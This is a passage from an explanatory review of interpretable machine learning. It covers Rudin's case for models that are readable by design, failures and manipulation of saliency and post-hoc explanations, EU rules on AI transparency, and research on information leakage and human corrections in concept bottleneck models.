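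She may also want to know what would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. Anyone who can run a model can find one by altering the inputs and watching the output, so the method works for black boxes too. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual doesn't help anyone weigh information from outside the model.

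The last reason to require interpretable models is responsibility. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter that described the air as good when other measurements showed it was dangerously bad, and outsiders never learned why. Rudin argues that companies profit from selling secret models without being accountable for individual predictions, even though a prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistyped entry. An interpretable model would help an investigator determine whether an error came from the data, the formula or the user.

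A legislature could make the seller liable even if no one understands the model, much as it can for a defective product. An investigator would also need records that no explanation of a model contains, such as who tested it and what the seller told the buyer. An interpretable model could also shift blame unfairly. For example, a radiologist who didn't notice that the model's score for bone spurs was wrong might be blamed for an error that began in the manufacturer's encoder.

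### Rudin's argument for models that are interpretable by design

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin adds that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models.

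The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from data whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or debt. In one of Rudin's examples, an algorithm called CORELS produced a model from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS.

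A comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about black-box machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. But Rudin also cites comparisons in which standard machine-learning methods, interpretable or not, predicted reoffending about equally well. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition for black-box models with explanations. One team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on that data.

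Readable models can also improve accuracy over the course of a project. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from messy records, some about cables from the 1890s. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by reading the models to find errors and false assumptions in the data, then reprocessing it.

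Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist because limited data are rarely enough to identify one best model. If a model is right about 70 percent of 1,000 test cases, its true accuracy could easily be almost 3 percentage points higher or lower, so quite different models can be equally defensible. Rudin calls the models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, and reasons that a large and varied set probably includes a simple model. This isn't guaranteed, however, and finding the simple model can take a lot of computation and knowledge of the field. Rudin considers the effort justified for high-stakes decisions, where the harm from a flawed model outweighs the analyst's extra work.

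Images are a harder case, because a short rule about pixels means nothing to a person. Rudin's example is a network that compares parts of a bird photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the original black box. But a neural network learns the similarity measure, so a user can see that the model matched two heads but not what made them similar. A CBM's encoder is opaque in the same way. The knee-grading system Knee-xRAI seemed to lose accuracy when it used only named measurements, so equal accuracy on images has to be shown case by case.

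### Unfaithful and manipulated explanations

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because a simple model it fitted to the scores depended on race. Rudin argues that this inference was mistaken because the simple model can't prove that COMPAS itself uses race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history. If COMPAS doesn't use race, a defendant given the simple model as an explanation would be disputing a calculation that was never part of the score. ProPublica's separate finding that COMPAS made different kinds of errors for black and white defendants doesn't depend on this model.

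A saliency map can be faithful and still explain little. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Some saliency maps depend very little on the model they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can only help people debug a model if it changes when the model does. They took trained networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, recomputing the maps after each step. Even when all the learned weights were gone, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM showed no change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any trained model. The maps from two other methods, the plain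 gradient and GradCAM, did change. The plain gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, and GradCAM does something similar for features in a late layer of the network.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but only guesses on new ones, so its saliency maps should differ greatly from those of a properly trained network. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, while the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted parts of the image that a viewer would find plausible.

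Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value had mixed results, and a linear model with two pixels shows why. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) and the product is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). When the second pixel is black, x₂ is 0, so its entry in the map is 0 whatever the weight. The map of a white digit on a black background therefore traces the digit even if the weights are random. Randomising the weights did scramble the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the label, but someone looking only at how strongly each pixel is highlighted could easily miss that.

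*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, because the randomisation test's results depend on the images. If an image contains only one object, a saliency map may outline that object whether or not the network has learned anything. The follow-up experiments used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to recognise the shape and another the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, so the original test may have been too strict. It is still hard to know when to trust a map of a real x-ray, since nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

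These failures are accidental, but Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. They attacked LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a decision by repeatedly altering the person's record and observing the black box's output. Many of the altered records don't resemble any real person's, so Slack and colleagues built a model that relied on race when a record looked real and on an irrelevant feature when it looked artificial. The explanations could then point to the irrelevant feature even though race determined the decisions about real people. Adebayo and colleagues cite similar attacks on saliency maps.

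An auditor with access to the model could expose this trick by changing only the race in real records and comparing the outputs. So the experiments don't rule out every post-hoc method, but they do give good reason to test a method before relying on it and to distrust explanations from a company with something to hide.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine already accepts treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors use both drugs because the evidence shows that they work.

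Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. If a black box is more accurate than the best interpretable model, requiring the interpretable one could likewise cause deaths, and some critics have called the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice".

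London also writes that a full justification would have to connect the recommendation to causal relationships in the field and to principles for acting on them. A CBM doesn't provide this, because its weights show how much a bone spur adds to the total but not why spurs accompany severe disease.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, though. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas the pneumonia models did worse on x-rays from elsewhere, and a new scanner can suddenly change the inputs. A hospital would have to keep repeating its tests, and these would have to be trials in which the model's advice decided who went home. Only a trial like that would have exposed the asthma pattern, and some of the patients in it might have died. The researchers instead found the pattern by reading a model.

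*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that a system helps nobody if clinicians ignore it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors alone are right 80 percent of the time and a black box is right 92 percent of the time, but doctors follow it for only half of their patients. Overall accuracy is then 86 percent, so an interpretable system that is right 90 percent of the time and that doctors always follow would do better. This is a practical reason to build interpretable systems, but it depends on how doctors behave. If they ignored the black box only out of habit, persuading them to always follow it would work better still, because accuracy would rise to 92 percent.

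Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticised the explanations themselves. A heat map over part of a lung shows which area influenced the model's prediction but not which feature of that area did. A doctor may assume it was the feature she would have looked for and be reassured without good reason. They recommended validating medical AI thoroughly instead of relying on explanations for individual patients.

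Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps but would also get rid of the black box. A readable model avoids part of the problem because its weights show how it actually calculates its output. But a concept name can lead people to the same assumption as a heat map. A doctor who reads "bone spur: 0.9" will probably assume that the model detected a spur. Experiments with users are needed to determine whether either kind of explanation helps people make better decisions.

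Anyone who wants to require interpretability needs a way to tell whether a model has it. In a widely cited 2016 essay, Lipton pointed out that researchers use the word for several properties, including whether a person could work through the whole calculation and whether each part of the model has a meaning. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim called for more rigorous evaluation. They distinguished tests with experts doing real tasks, tests with ordinary people doing simpler ones, and formal measures, such as model size, used in place of human tests.

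*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) finds that interpretability still has no measurable definition that holds across tasks, and argues that nobody can test a claim about interpretability without first choosing a definition. Researchers who study concept-based models usually measure task accuracy, concept accuracy and how much task accuracy rises as people correct more concepts.

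Rudin replies that accuracy has many measures too, and that people choose the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for research, but a legal requirement would need to be more specific. If the law only required an "interpretable" model, a company could offer a list of 200 rules that few people would read. A regulator could instead set a test for each use, such as how often trained users correctly predict the model's output for a new case.

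### What European law requires

*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and the circumstances that could affect them. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that the Act permits systems that lack this ability.

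Under *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A radiologist can override the grade from any model, interpretable or not. The article doesn't require that she be able to correct an intermediate step, which a CBM allows.

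Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must take measures against adversarial perturbations where appropriate. The article sets no numerical threshold but directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal problems in these provisions and in putting them into practice.

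None of these three articles applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

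*Article 86* of the Act also gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation uses an AI system to make a decision that significantly harms them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the categories of system in Annex III, but not medical devices that are high-risk only because of product-safety law. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much people can use it before then.

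People already have a stronger right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, when a computer alone makes a decision about them. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that she was creditworthy, although its assessment had found that she was not.

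In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a woman assessed by an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A court-appointed expert in Austria had recommended disclosing the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The Court of Justice suggested that it might instead be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

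The ruling covers both of Rudin's kinds of black box. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision because the model is too complicated. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out an explanation that only imitates the model's outputs, as ProPublica's did, although the Court did not discuss post-hoc methods. A company could still use a black box and comply by rerunning it on altered data and reporting the results.

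None of these rules requires a particular type of model. Rudin proposed one that would, by banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Under either proposal, a hospital's freedom to use a black box for x-rays would depend on how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

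## What theory says a concept bottleneck can guarantee

Koh and colleagues proved that, in one simplified setting, a linear CBM has a smaller average error than a linear end-to-end model trained with the same number of final labels. In this setting, the input X is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise with variance σC². The label Y is a weighted sum of the concepts plus random noise with variance σY².

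The result concerns excess error, which is a model's mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. Even the best predictor makes mistakes because of the noise. Koh and colleagues showed that, under independent training and as the number of examples n grows without limit,

(excess error of the CBM) / (excess error of the end-to-end model) ≤ ((k/d) · σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²).

Suppose ten concepts summarise an input of 1,000 numbers (k = 10, d = 1,000) and the label noise has four times the variance of the concept noise (σY² = 4σC²). The bound is then (0.01 × 4 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.208, so the CBM's excess error is at most about a fifth of the end-to-end model's. If the concept noise has four times the variance of the label noise, the bound is 0.802, so the guaranteed reduction in excess error is much smaller.

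The CBM gains because label noise affects fewer of its weights. An end-to-end model estimates 1,000 weights from final labels that contain both concept noise and label noise. A CBM learns how the input relates to the concepts from concept labels, which contain only concept noise, and uses the final labels to estimate only ten more weights.

Both excess errors shrink as the amount of data grows, so the advantage matters mainly when labels are scarce. With σC² = 1 and 5,000 examples, the formulas in the proof give a total error of about 6.25 for the end-to-end model and 5.26 for the CBM, including an unavoidable error of 5 in each. With 100,000 examples, the totals are 5.05 and 5.01.

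The proof also generously assumes that the true relationships are linear, that the concepts depend on separate and equally strong directions in the input, and that the test data come from the same source as the training data. The CBM learns its two parts from separate sets of n examples, so it sees twice as many examples. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the input affects the label only through the listed concepts, which is rarely true of real concept lists.

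### What an incomplete list costs

Suppose a doctor refers a patient (y = 1) if a knee x-ray shows a bone spur (c₁ = 1), joint space narrowing (c₂ = 1) or both. Each feature appears in half of all knees, independently of the other. The label is then y = c₁ OR c₂, which equals 1 for three knees in four.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A yes-or-no label that is "yes" with probability p has entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.811 bits for p = 0.75. Mutual information, written I, is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The referral is certain if the knee has a spur; otherwise it depends on narrowing and is a coin toss. Learning c₁ therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so c₁ carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about y.

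In these terms, a concept list is complete when the input adds almost no information about the label once the concept values are known, meaning that I(Y; X | C) is close to zero. For this task, a list with both spurs and narrowing is complete, while a list with only spurs leaves out 0.5 bits of information about the label, assuming that the x-ray shows narrowing clearly.

If the label predictor receives only the true value of c₁, it can classify at most 75 percent of knees correctly, because it has to guess whenever there is no spur. No training method can raise that limit. A designer can accept the lower accuracy, add narrowing to the list of concepts, or let the missing information reach the label predictor some other way.

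Parisini and colleagues measured this loss by training label predictors on true concept values. With a full list of concepts, accuracy was 100 percent on the CUB birds and 99.9 percent on HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images. Accuracy fell to about 84 percent on both after they removed many of the concepts. The full CUB list is complete only because the majority vote gave each species its own fixed set of concept values, so we can learn little from results on the full list about what happens when concepts are missing.

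Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete, since annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread elsewhere in the body, which none of the biopsy concepts describes. If the model can detect any hint of this in the image, training favours encoding that hint in the score for tumour grade.

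### How a score carries more than its concept

Mutual information gives leakage a precise definition. A concept score ĉ leaks information about the label y if it is more informative about y than the true concept value c is, or I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y). Parisini and colleagues call this concepts-task leakage. In interconcept leakage, the scores of two concepts are more informative about each other than their true values are.

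Take the referral task again, with spurs as the only listed concept. The scores below are invented.

| Spur (c₁) | Narrowing (c₂) | Referral (y) | Graded spur score | Rounded spur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Every graded score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. A label predictor that refers every patient with a score above 0.2 also has 100 percent task accuracy. The score therefore carries all 0.811 bits about y, although the presence of a spur accounts for only 0.311. The other 0.5 bits are about narrowing and are encoded in the difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.3, both of which a radiologist would read as "probably no spur".

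The surplus also breaks the correction mechanism. Suppose the radiologist confirms that a knee of the second type has no spur and changes its score from 0.3 to 0. The score is now below 0.2, so her accurate correction makes a correct referral decision incorrect.

Rounding gives the first two types of knee the same score, which leaves only the 0.311 bits that belong to the concept and lowers accuracy to 75 percent. The encoder could avoid this by giving the second type a score of 0.9, but the concept would then be wrong for a quarter of knees, which an ordinary test of concept accuracy would detect.

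### Leakage without an incentive

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a sequential CBM's encoder can leak even though it is trained without the label loss.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether each digit was odd or even. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers had removed all fours and fives from the training and test images. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, which gave no information about the task. Odd and even digits were equally common, so a label predictor using the true values would be right half the time. The label predictor trained on the encoder's graded scores was right 69 percent of the time.

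A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Images of different digits lie at different distances, so the score partly describes the kind of image. An image's position along the direction in which the images varied most was enough to predict odd or even with 86 percent accuracy, and the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with that position. The label predictor could use this information in the scores even though the encoder was not trained to help with the task.

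Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. They generated data from three independent yes-or-no concepts, with a label that was "yes" when at least two of the concepts were. A model given the true values of only two concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, and an ordinary network did. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Its score for each of those concepts predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas independent concepts should give 0.5.

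Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept didn't stop the leakage. The slot did not reliably represent that concept, and it sometimes held information about the others. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated also failed, because two uncorrelated quantities can still hold information about each other. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that leakage can be a useful warning sign. If graded scores predict the label much better than true yes-or-no values do, the concept list probably needs revising.

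They also doubt that hard concepts are a complete solution. When they defined concepts by randomly dividing the space of possible images, even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no values captured a good deal about the digits. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard CBMs have no leakage by definition. The two positions are compatible because each random concept carries only the information in its own value, but a long enough list of correct values can describe an image in detail even if none of them is relevant to the task.

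The same problem affects annotation-free CBMs, many of which compute each concept score by comparing a list of numbers that represents the image with another that represents the concept's name. If the image's list has 512 numbers, 512 sufficiently different concept scores are enough to recover the whole list by solving equations. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) cites studies in which even random concepts kept accuracy high as the number of concepts approached the length of the image's list. It gives the example of a model that could use "body paint" and "doors" to identify cats. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that correcting such scores can also reduce accuracy in one annotation-free design.

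### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the two definitions into scores between 0 and 1. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y)).

Dividing by H(y) expresses the information as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. In the referral example, the graded spur score gives 0.811/0.811 − 0.311/0.811 = 0.62, and the rounded score gives 0. A negative difference counts as 0, since it means that the encoder has learned the concept badly. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

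ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Averages over all concepts, or all pairs of concepts, give one figure of each kind for the whole model.

The researchers tested the measures by comparing them with a drop in accuracy that leakage should cause. To calculate this drop, they gave each model the true values of all its concepts, recorded its task accuracy, and subtracted that from the accuracy of a new label predictor trained on true values. A large drop means the model's own label predictor had come to depend on something other than the concepts.

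Such a gap may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. On 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, two CBMs both had perfect concept and task accuracy. They differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss. The gap was zero for the model with λ = 0.1 and 67 percentage points for the one with λ = 0.01. Both leakage scores correctly ranked the second model as leakier.

Across eight test settings, the correlation with the gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. An older measure, which trains extra networks to guess one concept from another's score, did worse in most settings, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.82. CTL worked best on synthetic data. On the skin lesions its correlation was 0.49, so it explained only about a quarter of the variation in the gap across models. That is useful for comparing designs but too weak to certify that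 a particular model is safe to correct. CTL and ICL also require true concept labels, which annotation-free CBMs usually lack.

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to look for causes of leakage:

- **Weak training on concepts.** Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. With λ above about 10, task accuracy dropped or leakage rose again.
- **Scores with more room than the concept needs.** Models that passed on logits leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, even with strong training on concepts.
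- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 types of model they compared.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** When the true rule was nonlinear and the label predictor was linear, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons.

The last cause creates a conflict in the design. People prefer linear label predictors because they can read the weights, but if a label is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present, no weighted sum of the true values can produce it. Training can compensate by distorting the concept scores, so the readable weights are applied to scores that no longer accurately represent the named concepts.

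Each vector in a concept embedding model can hold far more information than a single score. Parisini and colleagues point out that one such model kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB after its developers removed up to 90 percent of the concepts. In their own tests, stronger training on concepts made each vector more informative about its own concept but also about the others, and they found no setting that avoided this trade-off.

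### A loss that penalises the surplus

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the standard training loss. The concept loss penalises a score for failing to predict its concept, but not for containing other information. In the extreme case, the part of the model reserved for "bone spur" could encode the whole x-ray and still satisfy the loss, as long as the presence of a spur could be predicted from it. Limiting the model to k scores therefore does little to limit what information each one contains.

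Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that score Zⱼ holds about the input beyond the value of its concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty is proportional to the squared distance from that target. Suppose two knees with spurs have scores of 2.1 and 3.9. An ordinary concept loss barely penalises this difference, but the squared distance from the target is 0.81 for both scores, so the new penalty pushes both towards 3. The targets also provide a natural value to use when correcting a concept, which logit-based CBMs lack.

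Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes off the concept list to see what information about them remained in the scores. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about these attributes, beyond what the listed concepts revealed. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a minimal CBM under the strongest penalty. The first two datasets contain images of simple objects with known properties, and the other three contain photographs.

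| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, CBM | Uncertainty removed, minimal CBM | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple objects, the penalty removed all the measured leakage, and accuracy fell sharply because the listed concepts carried little information about the label. The ordinary CBM's near-perfect accuracy had come almost entirely from information outside those concepts. It also retained information irrelevant to the label, such as an object's vertical position, which the minimal CBM removed. The penalty was much less effective on photographs, particularly on CIFAR-10. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal is difficult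 when images vary a great deal.

Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the fall in accuracy from 99.9 to 24.9 percent as a defect, because concept accuracy hardly changed and the predictions rely less on information the concepts don't name. A user who needs the right answer still has a reason to choose another model.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on concept embedding models, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model can exceed the accuracy those concepts allow only by using other information in the input. He considers low accuracy a worse failing than an incomplete explanation, and he disputes the common claim that leakage necessarily makes corrections unreliable.

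He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the model retains all the information about the label that the listed concepts lack. The second, localisation, is that the information about each listed concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. In the referral example, a model with a spur score that reflects only spurs and a separate, unnamed number for narrowing would meet both conditions. Correcting the spur score would leave the information about narrowing intact.

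These conditions describe what the encoder passes on, so they cannot guarantee that the label predictor uses it well. He therefore adds a term to the training loss, L_int, which is the label loss when every listed concept is set to its true value. This penalises the label predictor if it does badly after a full set of corrections. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. For localisation, he only hypothesises that training favours simple solutions and that reading a concept from the place where corrections appear is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

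One experiment supports the hypothesis. He chose 22 internal units of an opaque network and overwrote them with true concept values during training, without penalising the network for predicting the concepts badly. The network learned to respond to corrections, and its own values for those units came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

His main test used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict CBM, trained independently, identified the species correctly 47.6 percent of the time. A hybrid CBM trained with L_int, whose label predictor also received 500 unlabelled numbers from the image, was correct 73.3 percent of the time. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937. The hybrid gained more from corrections overall.

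He then compared which five inputs had the largest weights for each species in each model's label predictor. The hybrid and the strict CBM shared 4.31 of the five on average, almost as many as two strict CBMs trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call the strict model interpretable but not a hybrid that uses the named concepts so similarly.

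The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from the unlabelled numbers, which nobody can interpret. The five largest weights can all belong to named concepts while hundreds of smaller weights together decide the species, just as thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large effect. The overlap shows that the hybrid uses its named concepts in a familiar way, but it doesn't measure how much each prediction depends on them.

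The experiments also limit the claim. Several leaky designs stopped benefiting from corrections when the concept list was incomplete, unless they used L_int. On a task with 9 of 85 animal attributes, jointly trained CBMs with L_int were more accurate than strict ones at first, but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. In these models the scores hold the missing information, so a correction erases it, as in the spur example. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make corrections fail when the inputs shift.

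### Partial corrections

L_int trains a model for the case where a person has corrected every concept. In practice, a radiologist might correct one or two. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when only some concepts are corrected, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. The team included researchers from both sides of the dispute, Espinosa Zarlenga and Parisini's co-author Christopher Banerji.

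They first proved that a correct intervention can do great harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Their construction has a listed concept C and a missing concept U, each 0 or 1, and a label Y = C + bU. The encoder outputs its guess Ĉ and an unlabelled number Z, which is 0 if Ĉ equals U and 1 otherwise. The label predictor computes U by comparing Z with the concept value it receives.

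Let b = 3 and let C and U both be 1, so the true label is 4. If the encoder wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0, then Z = 1. The label predictor correctly infers that U is 1 and predicts 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by 1. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, Z stays at 1, so the label predictor infers that U differs from the corrected concept and is therefore 0. It predicts 1, which is off by 3, and the squared error rises from 1 to 9. The harm grows without bound as b increases.

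The theorem shows that the two conditions are not enough, but the example is artificial. The prediction was already wrong before the correction, so the correction makes the errors larger but not more frequent. In a task where an answer is either right or wrong, accuracy would not change.

The experiments on birds are closer to practice. Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 CUB concepts and trained hybrid CBMs on each. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. An order counted as harmful if the average loss at any point before the last correction was higher than with no corrections. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss on average, but 91.2 percent of the orders were harmful. Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of the relevant information.

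Their explanation is that the label predictor learns during training to interpret the unlabelled numbers alongside the encoder's usual scores, including its usual mistakes. Correcting one score creates a combination that may not have appeared in training. This can happen even with a complete list of concepts, because correcting one of two related concepts can leave the pair with an unlikely combination of values.

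Another loss term, L_mono, penalises the model during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the label loss. Adding it reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 percent and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, with task accuracy almost unchanged at about 78 percent. These increases are small, and an order counts as harmful however slight the increase, so the 91.2 percent figure exaggerates the practical danger. But the increases are averages over many photographs, which can conceal large increases for a few. The orders used in training and testing were also random, while real users don't choose concepts at random.

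### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Parisini and colleagues consider a CBM interpretable if a person can trace its output "deterministically and uniquely" to the level of meaningful concepts. Almudévar and colleagues apply a similar standard to each part of the model, saying that a part's concept should fully explain its content. Any leakage counts against a model under either standard, even if it improves predictions and corrections.

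Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the field's usual measures of accuracy and response to corrections, and uses the label predictor's weights as supporting evidence. By these measures, a leaky model can equal or beat a strict one. He adds that even a strict CBM can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. This is doubtful for a model with hard concepts, because its output follows entirely from the values of the listed concepts. Such a model can't explain the part of the true label that those values don't determine.

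Two birds with the same 22 concept values must receive the same species label in a strict CBM with hard concepts, but they can receive different labels in the hybrid. A user who reads the hybrid's scores cannot tell why the labels differ. She may still be able to predict what a correction would do, provided that the model has been trained to respond well to partial corrections.

The two sides therefore give opposite advice to someone whose concept list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues would train several label predictors on the true concept values. If even the most flexible one were inaccurate and no further concepts were available, they would conclude that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga would build the leaky model, train it to respond to corrections, and treat its concepts as a partial explanation.

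## Experiments on accuracy and human correction

In the first experiments with modern CBMs, a bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on bird photographs but not on knee x-rays. Koh and colleagues trained CBMs in all three ways, along with end-to-end networks for comparison, and tested them on images not used in training. The table gives the knee error as a root mean square error, where 1 is a full grade on the four-level scale.

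| Model | Knees: error in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network trained on concepts too, without a bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The joint CBM graded knees slightly better than the end-to-end network but made about 14 percent more mistakes on birds. The CBM had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from concept labels that the end-to-end network never received. The network in the last row also received these labels, but it learned to predict the concepts as a side task and didn't base its final prediction on them. It nearly matched the joint CBM on knees and beat it by 3.7 percentage points on birds. Most of the improvement on knees therefore seems to come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck.

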